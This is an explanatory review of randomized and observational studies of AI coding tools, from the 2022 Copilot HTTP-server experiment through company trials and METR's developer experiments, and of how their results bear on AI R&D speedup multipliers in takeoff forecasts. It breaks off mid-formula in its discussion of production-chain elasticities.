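# Field experiments on AI coding productivity as evidence for research speedup estimates

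## What is a research speedup estimate, and what did the first Copilot experiment add?

A research speedup estimate is a figure for how much faster AI research advances because researchers use AI. The companies that build the leading AI models also write much of their own code with those models, so better models may help them build the next ones sooner. Nobody can observe this speedup directly, because there is no identical company working without AI to compare against. The available evidence consists of surveys of researchers, records of how much code a company produces, and a handful of experiments, run between 2022 and 2024, that gave an AI tool to randomly chosen programmers. Only the experiments separate the tool's effect from other differences between people, but they measured programming, which is one part of research.

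### What the estimates are for

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI development, defines the AI R&D progress multiplier as the number of weeks a leading AI company would need, without AI help, to match the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with that help. If the company would need five weeks, the multiplier is 5. Algorithmic progress means improvement in what the company can get out of a given amount of computing power. Compute, the computing power used to run experiments and train models, stays nearly fixed in both cases, so progress from buying more chips does not count. In the case without AI help, researchers may still use AI models as the subjects of experiments, and only models newer than 2024 are off limits.

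Forecasters need the multiplier to turn research effort into dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that humans alone would need about four years to get from an AI that matches the best human coders to one that matches the best human AI researchers. They also guessed that the multiplier would rise from 5 to 25 along the way, which cut the four years to about four months. They describe the 5 as "just a guess", and halving both multipliers would roughly double the wait.

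The present-day speedup also matters because it offers an early check on such forecasts. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, says its author would substantially shorten his forecasts if the current gain to staff proved much higher than he expects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies and governments track the speedup for a more practical reason, which is to learn whether human review can keep up with research that AI accelerates. It notes that most of the existing data consists of benchmark scores, and that it is unclear how a good score translates into productivity at work.

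When the AI 2027 forecasters asked in late 2024, four researchers at frontier AI companies estimated that AI was speeding up progress at their whole company by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.2. The wider set of answers that the forecasters had gathered by March 2025 ranged from just over 1.05 to 2. This evidence is thin because few people answered and because, judging by their other answers, at least two of them had confused the productivity of researchers with the pace of research, which would push their estimates up. The forecasters' own figure for December 2024 was 1.05, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since revised its estimates for that period downward.

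The survey is now a historical baseline. In the group's update for the second quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo put the speedup for software engineers at AI companies at 2, and cited an internal Anthropic survey from April with an average answer of 4. Some of the rise from 1.1 or 1.2 is surely real, but the new numbers describe coding and staff productivity, while the 2024 question was about research progress.

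### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, uses separate symbols for the quantities. The coding speedup, *g*, is the time a coding task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a two-hour task now takes one hour, *g* is 2.

The code output ratio, *M*, is the amount of code a person produces over a period with AI, divided by what the same person would have produced without it. Suppose a programmer used to write code for 20 hours a week and the tool doubles coding speed. If the programmer still codes for 20 hours, *M* is 2. If some of the saved time goes to meetings and planning, and coding falls to 15 hours, *M* is 1.5. If coding rises to 25 hours, *M* is 2.5, which is higher than *g*. *M* can also fall short of a measured *g* because an experimenter times one task, while a working week includes many others, some of which the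 tool barely helps.

Researcher uplift, *U*, is the factor by which AI raises the value of a researcher's total work, including reading, thinking, choosing experiments and interpreting them. Writing twice as much code rarely doubles that value, because some of the code is padding and some serves purposes that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for looking at long-running AI jobs and a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used the coding sessions of seven METR staff to estimate how much time they saved on tasks where they used an AI coding agent, a system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. It reported factors from about 1.5 to about 13 and treated them as a soft upper bound on the true gain. For the same reason,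 METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers both how much more value they created with AI and how long their tasks would have taken without it.

How far *U* lags behind *M* depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ: how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Kwa illustrates the extremes with shoes and spreads. Left shoes are useless without right shoes, so doubling the supply of left shoes alone yields no more pairs, and σ is zero. Butter and margarine replace each other easily, and σ is high. If code and the rest of research are like shoes, a flood of code leaves the researcher waiting on ideas and decisions. If they are more like butter and margarine, extra code is worth almost as much as extra anything. (*U* can exceed *M*, but only if AI also helps with the parts of the job that are not coding.)

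The last step is research progress itself, which the multiplier describes. Researchers are only one of its inputs. A team that writes its experiments in half the time still has to wait for them to run, and the company has a limited number of chips to run them on. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) guesses that in April 2026 engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were working as if they were 1.6 times faster, while AI progress as a whole was only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. (AI progress as a whole is broader than the multiplier because it includes gains from larger training runs.) By these figures, at least two thirds of the engineering gain did not carry over to overall progress.

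### The experiment

None of the figures so far comes from a randomized controlled trial, an experiment in which chance decides who gets the tool. People who choose to use a new tool differ from people who don't. They may be keener or better programmers, or have work that suits the tool. Random assignment spreads these differences evenly between the groups, apart from luck, and a confidence interval shows how much luck could affect the result. If researchers repeated a trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true average effect. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

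Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, report what they believe was the first controlled experiment on how AI tools affect productivity in professional software development. They ran it from May 15 to June 20, 2022, just before GitHub Copilot went on general sale. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool that used OpenAI's Codex model to suggest the next lines, or a whole function, as the programmer typed.

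The team advertised a job on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Of 166 people who received an offer, 95 accepted. Most were between 25 and 34 and lived in India or Pakistan, and the average coding experience was six years. After they signed the contract, the team randomly assigned 45 of them to the treated group, which got Copilot and a one-minute video about it, and 50 to the control group, which got neither. Both groups could search the web and use Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

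All participants had the same assignment, which was to write a small HTTP server in JavaScript. An HTTP server is a program that answers a browser's requests for web pages. The instructions called this one a "toy", and it didn't have to use a network. It took a request as text and returned the contents of a file if the file existed, or an error code if the file didn't exist or the request made no sense. The assignment came with twelve automatic tests, which participants could read but not change. Each participant was timed from when they opened a personal copy of the assignment until a submission first passed all twelve tests.

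Programmers who finished within 30 minutes earned $160, and pay fell in steps to $20 for those who needed more than 150 minutes.

| | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 45 | 50 |
| Finished | 35 (78%) | 35 (70%) |
| Average time of finishers | 71 minutes | 161 minutes |
| Participants' own estimate of the gain | 35% | 35% |
| Average price named in the exit survey, per month | $27.25 | $16.91 |

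The difference in time is large, and chance alone would rarely produce one that large (p = 0.0017). The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rate runs from 11 percentage points lower with Copilot to 25 points higher, so the trial doesn't show whether Copilot helped more people finish.

People who had just used Copilot estimated a 35% gain on average. The control group gave the same average estimate after only watching a one-minute demonstration. Both estimates were below the measured gain. The treated group seems to have learned little about its own speed from an hour with the tool.

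### What "55.8% faster" means

The abstract states that the treated group finished "55.8% faster", and readers have repeated the phrase ever since. It is a statement about time. The average fell from 160.89 to 71.17 minutes, which is 55.8% less. For a speedup one has to divide the old time by the new one: 160.89 / 71.17 gives 2.26. In general, if a tool saves a fraction *s* of the time, then

*g* = 1 / (1 − *s*).

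A programmer who kept up that pace would complete 126% more such tasks in a day, not 55.8% more. Peng and colleagues confuse the two figures when they discuss what "a 55.8% increase in productivity" would do for the American economy.

Converting time saved into a speed ratio also makes the uncertainty look larger. The 95% interval for time saved runs from 21% to 89%. As a speed ratio, it runs from 1 / 0.79, about 1.3, to 1 / 0.11, about 9. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Copilot sped up this task, but poor evidence of how much. A forecast that treats 2.26 as a measured constant ignores this uncertainty.

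### How far to trust it

The headline result compares average completion times among the 70 people who finished. Random assignment made the original groups of 45 and 50 comparable, but it does not guarantee that the 35 finishers in each are comparable, because 10 people dropped out of the first group and 15 out of the second. If Copilot helped some weak programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, the treated average includes slow people whose counterparts are missing from the control average, and the true effect is larger than the reported one. If slow programmers were more likely to give up with Copilot than without it, the true effect is smaller. Comparing medians for everyone assigned, with dropouts counted as slowest, would avoid the problem, since more than half of each group finished.

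Five people in the treated group never completed the sign-up and started the task without Copilot. If their times stayed in the treated average, they probably diluted the effect. All four people who took more than 300 minutes were in the control group, but Peng and colleagues found that the result held without them.

The pay scale may also have affected the results, which the paper does not discuss. Finishing sooner earned no extra money after 150 minutes, and the average finisher in the control group took longer than that. The job advert also named Copilot and mentioned work "with or without" AI help, so people in the control group knew that others had a tool they lacked. We don't know whether that made them try harder or discouraged them.

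Peng worked at Microsoft Research, Kalliamvakou and a third author at GitHub, and the fourth author at MIT. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. GitHub first published the result in a company blog post, *Research* (2022), some months before the paper. Random assignment and automatic scoring make the times hard to manipulate, but the company's staff were free to choose the task, and that choice probably matters more than anything else on this list.

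One commenter on the 2022 post *GitHub Copilot productivity experiment* expected the result to be an upper bound, because an HTTP server is a common, clearly specified program with many examples online, Copilot had seen a lot of JavaScript, and most programmers mostly modify existing code rather than start from nothing. Another disagreed about the last point and found that Copilot worked best when extending a file, because it could use the surrounding code.

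Later evidence mostly supports the first commenter. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the consultancy McKinsey found roughly similar time savings on set tasks among more than forty of its own developers, but that every study extending to a broader population, including the largest company trials, found smaller savings. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 productivity studies and found a large average effect in laboratory settings. The effects in companies and open-source projects were much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

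Peng and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They wrote that they had chosen a standardized task to get a precise measurement, rather than one where developers collaborate on large projects, and that the benefit might differ for other tasks and languages. They did not examine code quality, which AI could improve by suggesting better code than the programmer would write, or damage if the programmer stopped paying attention. The twelve tests checked whether the server worked, but not whether a colleague could maintain it.

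The researchers put more weight on a finding that less experienced programmers gained more, and they hoped this might help people start software careers. They estimated that each extra year of experience was associated with about eight minutes less time saved. But that result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.063), and the analysis tested eight characteristics on a small sample.

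The sample is also unusual for estimating research speed, because these freelancers reported coding for nine hours of the working day. For them, coding faster meant doing nearly the whole job faster. When Kwa asked around about AI researchers, the typical answer was that coding took up about half of their time before AI.

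## What happened when companies ran trials on their own engineers?

Between 2022 and 2024, Microsoft, Accenture, an electronics manufacturer and Google each tested AI coding tools on their own engineers. These engineers worked with colleagues, managers and large existing programs, so their work was closer to that of AI researchers than the toy server task Peng and colleagues gave to freelancers was. The first three companies ran field experiments, in which engineers did their ordinary jobs. Google timed its engineers on an assigned task.

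### Three companies hand out Copilot

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the three field experiments together in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. All three tested versions of GitHub Copilot from 2022 and 2023, when it was still an autocomplete tool.

Microsoft started in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, most of them in the United States. It offered Copilot by email to a random half, choosing some people individually and others as whole teams. Accenture, a consulting and IT services company, began in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia. It offered Copilot to 61% of them, added a training session and asked managers to encourage its use. The manufacturer, an unnamed Fortune 100 company, invited all 3,054 of its developers in the autumn of 2023, but in random order. It split 432 teams into six weekly waves, according to Peng's (2024) entry in the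 American Economic Association's trial registry. The last wave could therefore serve as a control group for only about six weeks, compared with five months at Accenture and almost eight months at Microsoft.

For most of Microsoft's eight-month trial, the treated and control groups worked in nearly the same way. Only 8.5% of the treated group signed up in the first two weeks. ChatGPT had not come out yet, and Cui and colleagues suspect that many people overlooked the invitation email. Two reminders in February 2023 raised take-up to 42.5% within two weeks. By then the control group had also heard about AI coding tools and was asking for access, and Microsoft granted it in April, earlier than planned. Take-up at Accenture rose faster but levelled off at a little over 60%.

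### From an offer to an effect

Comparing the developers who used Copilot with those who didn't would bring back the problem that random assignment is meant to solve. Cui and colleagues instead compared everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, and then scaled up the difference. Suppose 40% of people accept an offer, and the whole group that received it completes 4% more work. If those who ignored the email worked as before, the entire gain came from the 40% who accepted, and they must have gained 10% on average:

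effect on adopters = effect of the offer / difference in take-up.

Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. It assumes that the offer changes output only by getting people to use the tool. An Accenture manager who promoted Copilot and also pressed the team to deliver more would violate that assumption.

Cui and colleagues found that offering engineers Copilot raised output by only 3.9% at Microsoft and 9.4% at Accenture in the weeks before the control groups got access. Adjusting for take-up gives estimates of 22% and 19% for engineers who adopted it. Microsoft's figure rises so much because take-up over those weeks was, on average, only about 18 percentage points higher among engineers offered Copilot than in the control group.

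The scaling adds no information because it multiplies the effect and its standard error by the same factor. The standard error measures how far an estimate is typically off by chance. Pooled over the two companies, the offer raised output by an estimated 4.7%, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, which is too uncertain to rule out zero effect.

A manager deciding whether to buy licences may care most about the effect of offering engineers the tool. The effect on engineers who adopt it is more useful for research speedup estimates, since staff at AI companies now use these tools routinely. But that effect was estimated for people whom an email or a manager could persuade to use the tool in 2023, and others might gain more or less.

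### The pooled result

The main outcome was the number of pull requests per week. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before they become part of the main program. Counting pull requests measures throughput, or how many units of work a person completes in a period.

To get more out of the data, Cui and colleagues also used the months after the control groups got access, and gave most weight to the weeks in which take-up differed most. These are their main estimates of the effect on adopters:

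| | Developers analysed | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error | Share of pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | +17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,030 | +54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| Pooled | 4,867 | +26.1% | 10.3 | |

The errors are large for trials of this size because developers submit pull requests infrequently and irregularly. The count was zero in almost two thirds of the weekly records at Microsoft and 87% of those at Accenture. Only Microsoft's result is statistically significant on its own.

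The pooled figure weights each result by the inverse of its squared standard error, so that precise results count for more. With the unrounded inputs, the weights are 1/12.88² = 0.00603 for Microsoft, 1/18.72² = 0.00285 for Accenture and 1/42.63² = 0.00055 for the manufacturer, which add up to 0.00943. The average is

(0.00603 × 27.38 + 0.00285 × 17.94 + 0.00055 × 54.03) / 0.00943 = 26.08%,

and its standard error is 1/√0.00943 = 10.3. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. The manufacturer supplied most of the developers but hardly affects the answer, because its control group disappeared so quickly. The 26% is mainly a result about Microsoft in early 2023.

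The pooled estimate is also statistically significant only when weeks with a large gap in take-up get extra weight. Without that weighting, it falls to 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1, and the interval includes zero. The weighting has a sensible rationale, and other economists had used similar methods.

Cui and colleagues left a fourth trial out of the main result. Accenture had started this earlier experiment in April 2023 and abandoned it when the company laid off 19,000 people that month, including 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who stayed, the estimated effect on pull requests was −39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Microsoft had not logged who in the control group was using Copilot, which is a fair reason to exclude the trial. Including the trial lowers the pooled result to 21.3%.

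The paper also gives a much lower estimate, 6.2%, that doesn't rely on the random offer. It compares the change in developers' output after they adopted Copilot with the change over the same weeks among developers who had not adopted it. The standard error is only 1.7, but the estimate is misleading if people adopt the tool just as their workload is changing for other reasons. This may have happened at Accenture, where this method gives 53% and the experiment gives 18%.

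Still, 6.2% lies just inside the experimental interval, and other studies have found similar effects. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies of Copilot's gradual release to programmers. One found 6% more merged pull requests and the other 5.5% more commits, the small saved changes that make up a pull request. Both measured the effect of having access, so they are most comparable to the 4.7% that the company trials found from merely offering the tool. Together these results make the lower half of the 6–46% range more believable than the upper half.

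### More code, but how good?

More pull requests are a gain only if they contain as much useful work as before. At Microsoft, the share of pull requests that reviewers approved rose by about 10% after developers adopted Copilot. The number of review comments, conflicts with other people's changes and time to completion did not clearly change. At Accenture, developers ran 92% more builds, which compile and test their code, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues suggest that some developers may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and running the program to see whether they worked.

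In January 2024, GitHub interpreted a randomized trial at Accenture more favourably, presenting an 84% increase in successful builds as a sign of better code. But the number of successful builds can rise just because engineers run many more builds, even if a smaller share of them succeed. Cui and colleagues estimated that builds rose by 92% and the success rate fell by 17%, which together would produce nearly 60% more successful builds and many more failed ones.

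### Google's trial

Google's researchers thought Peng's experiment was too unlike the work done at a large company. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes their own trial. In the summer of 2024 they recruited 96 full-time Google engineers and randomly assigned half to switch on three AI features in Google's internal code editor and half to switch them off. One feature completed code as the engineer typed, another adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and the third wrote or changed code in response to a request in plain English.

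Participants had to build a service that logged messages from a fictional product. They started with ten unfamiliar files containing 474 lines of code, and had to edit the program, its data structures and its tests until every test passed. Paradis, Murillo and colleagues (2025), in *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools*, explain that the team used Peng's server task as a guide but wanted something a Google engineer might do on an ordinary day. Their first version was too long for a 90-minute session, so they kept trimming it until three engineers in a row had finished without help.

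Of the 96 participants, 93 finished. The average time was 96 minutes with AI and 114 without (p = 0.038). The significance test used the logarithm of each time, so it compared times proportionally and kept a few very slow participants from dominating the result.

By chance, random assignment put more heavy coders in the AI group. In that group, 44% of the engineers reported coding for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the control group, and engineers who coded that much finished sooner with or without AI. After adjusting for coding hours, seniority and earlier use of AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more. The adjusted result is no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.086), so a modest gain is likely but not established.

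These features were already available across Google, so some engineers in the control group had to give up tools they normally used. If losing them slowed those engineers down, the measured gain is larger than what someone who had never had the tools would gain.

### Why 1.27 and 1.26 are not the same result

A 21% time saving corresponds to a coding speedup, *g*, of 1 / 0.79, or 1.27. Cui and colleagues' adopters completed 26% more pull requests, a ratio of 1.26. Paradis and colleagues say that their estimate aligns with the earlier one, but the two may not be independent confirmations.

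But Google timed a single task, while Cui and colleagues counted output over whole weeks, including meetings, reviews and days without coding. Their ratio roughly estimates the code output ratio, *M*, using pull requests as a proxy for code. Suppose coding makes up half of the work behind a typical pull request and AI doesn't speed up the other half. A coding speedup of 1.27 then shortens the whole job to 0.5 + 0.5 / 1.27 = 0.89 of its former length, so a developer who works the same hours completes only 12% more pull requests. Completing 26% more would require a coding speedup of about 1.7.

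The count can also rise without any increase in *g* if people code for more of the week or split their work into smaller pull requests. Cui and colleagues expect the size of a pull request to stay fairly stable within a company. They estimate that commits rose by only 14%, which raises some doubt about that, but the standard error of 10 percentage points is too large to settle it.

Both ratios are far below the 2.26 of the first Copilot experiment. Cui and colleagues understate the gap because they compare their 26% gain in output with Peng's time saving. They say their figure is lower because Copilot suits some tasks better than others and because developers do much besides coding.

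The second reason cannot explain Google's result, because Google also timed a coding task. Paradis and colleagues put more weight on the participants, because Peng's freelancers were a much more mixed group and about half of them earned less than $10,000 a year. The task probably mattered at least as much. Google's engineers had to work out how unfamiliar files and internal systems fitted together, while the freelancers wrote a short, standard program from scratch. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since the lower end of the interval for the first experiment is a 21% time saving, the same as Google's estimate.

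### Testing one's own product

Two of the six people who wrote up the company experiments work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Their co-author Mert Demirer of MIT stressed to MIT Sloan that the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analysed the data. Google's team evaluated tools it had built. It acknowledges the risk of bias and explains that outsiders could not easily have run the trial because the tools and code were confidential.

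Random assignment still leaves researchers free to choose the outcomes, weeks and statistical methods unless they publish a plan in advance. The three field experiments had no such plan, and Peng's registry entry dates from October 2024, after they had ended. An early preview, *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, put the gain in pull requests at 13% to 22% for Microsoft and 8% to 9% for Accenture, depending on the specification. The later estimates, made after the data and methods had changed, were 27% and 18%. The difference shows how much room the analysis left for different results. Nothing indicates that anyone sought a bigger number, and the paper reports the abandoned trial and the 6.2%, neither of which would help sell Copilot.

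Research on the wider literature helps only indirectly here. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) found no significant difference between the results of gray literature, such as industry reports, and those of other studies. The type of measurement did matter: 71% of results based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. The four companies' headline results all use objective measures.

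### Junior and senior staff

Cui and colleagues report in their abstract that less experienced developers adopted Copilot more often and gained more from it. The evidence on adoption is good. At Microsoft, 82% of developers with short tenure eventually tried the tool, against 72% of those with longer tenure. The evidence for larger gains is weaker, because the differences could easily have arisen by chance. Pull requests rose by 39% for adopters with short tenure and 13% for the rest (p = 0.21), and by 40% for junior staff and 7% for senior staff (p = 0.13). Long-serving developers were also more likely to drop Copilot after trying it, which would lower their average gain even if the tool helped those who kept using it.

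Google's estimate is in the opposite direction, with senior engineers gaining slightly more, but it is too uncertain (p = 0.706) to be much of a contradiction. Paradis and colleagues suggest that engineers still had to do a lot of checking and editing when they used the AI features, and that experienced engineers do this better.

Across the wider literature, Wittig and colleagues found that juniors tend to benefit more than seniors. Results for seniors ranged from gains that only experienced developers saw to declines. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference by experience level, but they had few studies to compare.

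Part of the disagreement may come from what each trial counted. Senior developers at a company like Microsoft spend much of their time reviewing code, planning and helping colleagues, and their own pull requests don't reflect that work. Google gave everyone the same task but admitted only engineers who knew C++ and had at least a year at the company, so its trial had no real beginners for comparison. The disagreement matters for estimates of research speed because AI companies employ many highly experienced programmers. A forecaster who thinks they resemble Microsoft's senior staff would start from a gain of 7% rather than 26%.

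## Do the gains hold for experts, newer tools and finished software?

In early 2025 METR tested AI tools on programmers who had worked on the same code for years, and the tools slowed them down. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many programmers refused to work without AI. Economists have since used records of what programmers produce before and after they adopt a tool. These records cover far more people and later stages of the work, but nobody assigned the tools at random.

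### Experienced developers on their own projects

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The developers had spent an average of five years on their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they could not use any AI, including autocomplete. They reported their own hours, including time spent on changes reviewers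 requested, and usually recorded their screens.

The tasks were real work, unlike those in the Peng and Google experiments. Developers also defined them before random assignment, so splitting the same work into more pull requests could not inflate the result, as it might have in the company trials.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), which is a coding speedup, *g*, of 1 / 1.19, or 0.84. The raw gap was 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed were by chance slightly harder, and the 19% adjusts for this.

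Almost nobody expected a slowdown. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts who read a description of the trial predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. Peng's freelancers underestimated their gain, so people can misjudge their own speed in either direction.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

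- The developers expected too much of AI, which may be why they kept using tools they were free to ignore.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The tools missed unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.
- The output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work.

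Inexperience with the tools could also explain the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down about as much as the rest, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. These comparisons are weak because the study had only 16 developers, as Becker and colleagues warn. Developers who rely heavily on AI may also have been less willing to take part.

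The result is good evidence that AI can slow down experts on code they know well. It doesn't cover small new projects or unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues thought large speedups were possible. The models used in the study are also long out of date. Even at the time, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a task on some of these projects by itself, though it typically left out documentation or tests that the project required.

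### People who will not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, and more of the developers used coding agents than in the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the results are hard to use.

Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). These are coding speedups of 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include zero effect. The change in returning developers' results suggests that the tools had improved, but METR (2026) considers the data only very weak evidence of how much.

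The main problem was that some developers stayed out of the trial and others kept tasks out of it. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

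For example, suppose AI cuts the time for half of a developer's tasks by 10% and for the other half by 50%, and that all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 30%. If the developer submits only the first kind, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, even if the researchers randomize the submitted tasks properly.

| Problem in the second trial | Likely effect on the measured speedup |
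|---|---|
| Keen AI users decline to take part | Too low |
| Developers hold back tasks where AI would help most | Too low |
| METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Too low, because people had less reason to put up with working without AI |
| Some developers leave tasks unfinished when they can't use AI | Too low if they abandon the longest ones |
| Developers do other work while agents run | Too low if they count all the waiting time, too high if they leave out time spent supervising |
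| AI changes the quality of the code, or how many tests and documents come with it | Either direction |

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound. That conclusion assumes that people who expect large gains from AI get them, and in the first trial such expectations were badly wrong. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tested the assumption with METR's public data. AI cut time by 6% across the whole sample. It cut time by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. Developers' expectations therefore seem to have some predictive value, although TFD did not estimate the uncertainty and tried several cut-offs before settling on an hour.

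TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing data. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled those with the largest gains in the sample, the overall saving would be about 20%. These assumptions favour a large speedup, but the true saving could be higher, because the calculation allows for nothing close to a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without it.

Assigning people, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI would stop participants from picking tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the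 others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This design measures the gain from one model to the next, so calculating the total gain over working without AI would still require an estimate of the older model's gain.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Surveys can reach people who refuse to join trials. In METR's early-2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. On three questions about the value of their work, the median gains were lower, between 1.4-fold and twofold.

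METR (2026) explains the gap with an engineer who works eight hours a day. A document and a pull request each take an hour, and the engineer completes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and now completes four documents and eight pull requests. There are three ways to describe the gain:

- **Old tasks:** the original workload now takes 6 hours instead of 8, a factor of 1.33.
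- **New tasks:** the new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, a factor of 1.5.
- **Value:** if value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, a factor of 1.41.

The gap between the three speedup factors grows as AI saves more time. If a pull request once took five hours and now takes one, the factors are 1.67 for old tasks, 3 for new tasks and 2.24 for value. People who estimate how long last month's work would have taken without AI are estimating the factor for new tasks, which is the highest of the three.

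This ordering holds if people divide their time to produce as much value as possible and know how much AI speeds up each task. The first trial suggests that people often don't know how much AI speeds up their work.

There are other reasons to doubt the survey's numbers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

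### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and Microsoft's internal data to find out when each developer adopted an AI tool. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that take a task and submit a pull request.

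Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier date because a developer who seemed to be working without AI in 2025 might have been using it privately, which was less likely a year before. They then compared how much each developer's output changed from that developer's own earlier average. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation had passed.

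| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228.2% | 741.3% | 658.3% | 1,627.8% |
| Commits | 35.9% | 109.1% | 33.6% | 178.6% |
| Pull requests | 11.0% | 65.5% | 71.8% | 148.3% |
| Projects worked on | 13.6% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 52.9% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 20.3% | – | 30.5% |

The paper's headline results are rounded sums of its estimates for each type of tool. Commits rise by 40% with autocomplete and by 140% once interactive agents are added. With autonomous agents as well, commits rise by 180%, but projects rise by only 50% and releases (packaged versions of a program) by 30%. Autonomous agents cannot publish releases themselves. The estimates come from different groups of people, since the autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, and nobody observed one group of developers moving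 through all three stages.

The code output ratio, *M*, therefore depends heavily on what one counts. It is about 17 for lines of code, 2.8 for commits and 1.3 for releases. Kwa analyses the eightfold rise in merged code per day that Anthropic reported for 2026. That measure comes early in the sequence from writing code to releasing software.

The averages also give a developer who rarely codes as much weight as one who codes all day. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. In the study, interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The lower figure, though still large, is probably the better guide to full-time programmers.

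Newer models seem to have helped. Among the first people to adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain in commits was fairly flat for months and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If the gain had grown only because users were learning the tool, it would probably have risen more steadily.

### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a chain of production in which lines of code become files, files become commits, and so on up to releases. At each stage someone has to put in more work, such as checking or combining what came from the stage before. If *G* is the factor by which output has risen at one stage, the factor at the next stage is

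*G*(next) = [θ*G*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

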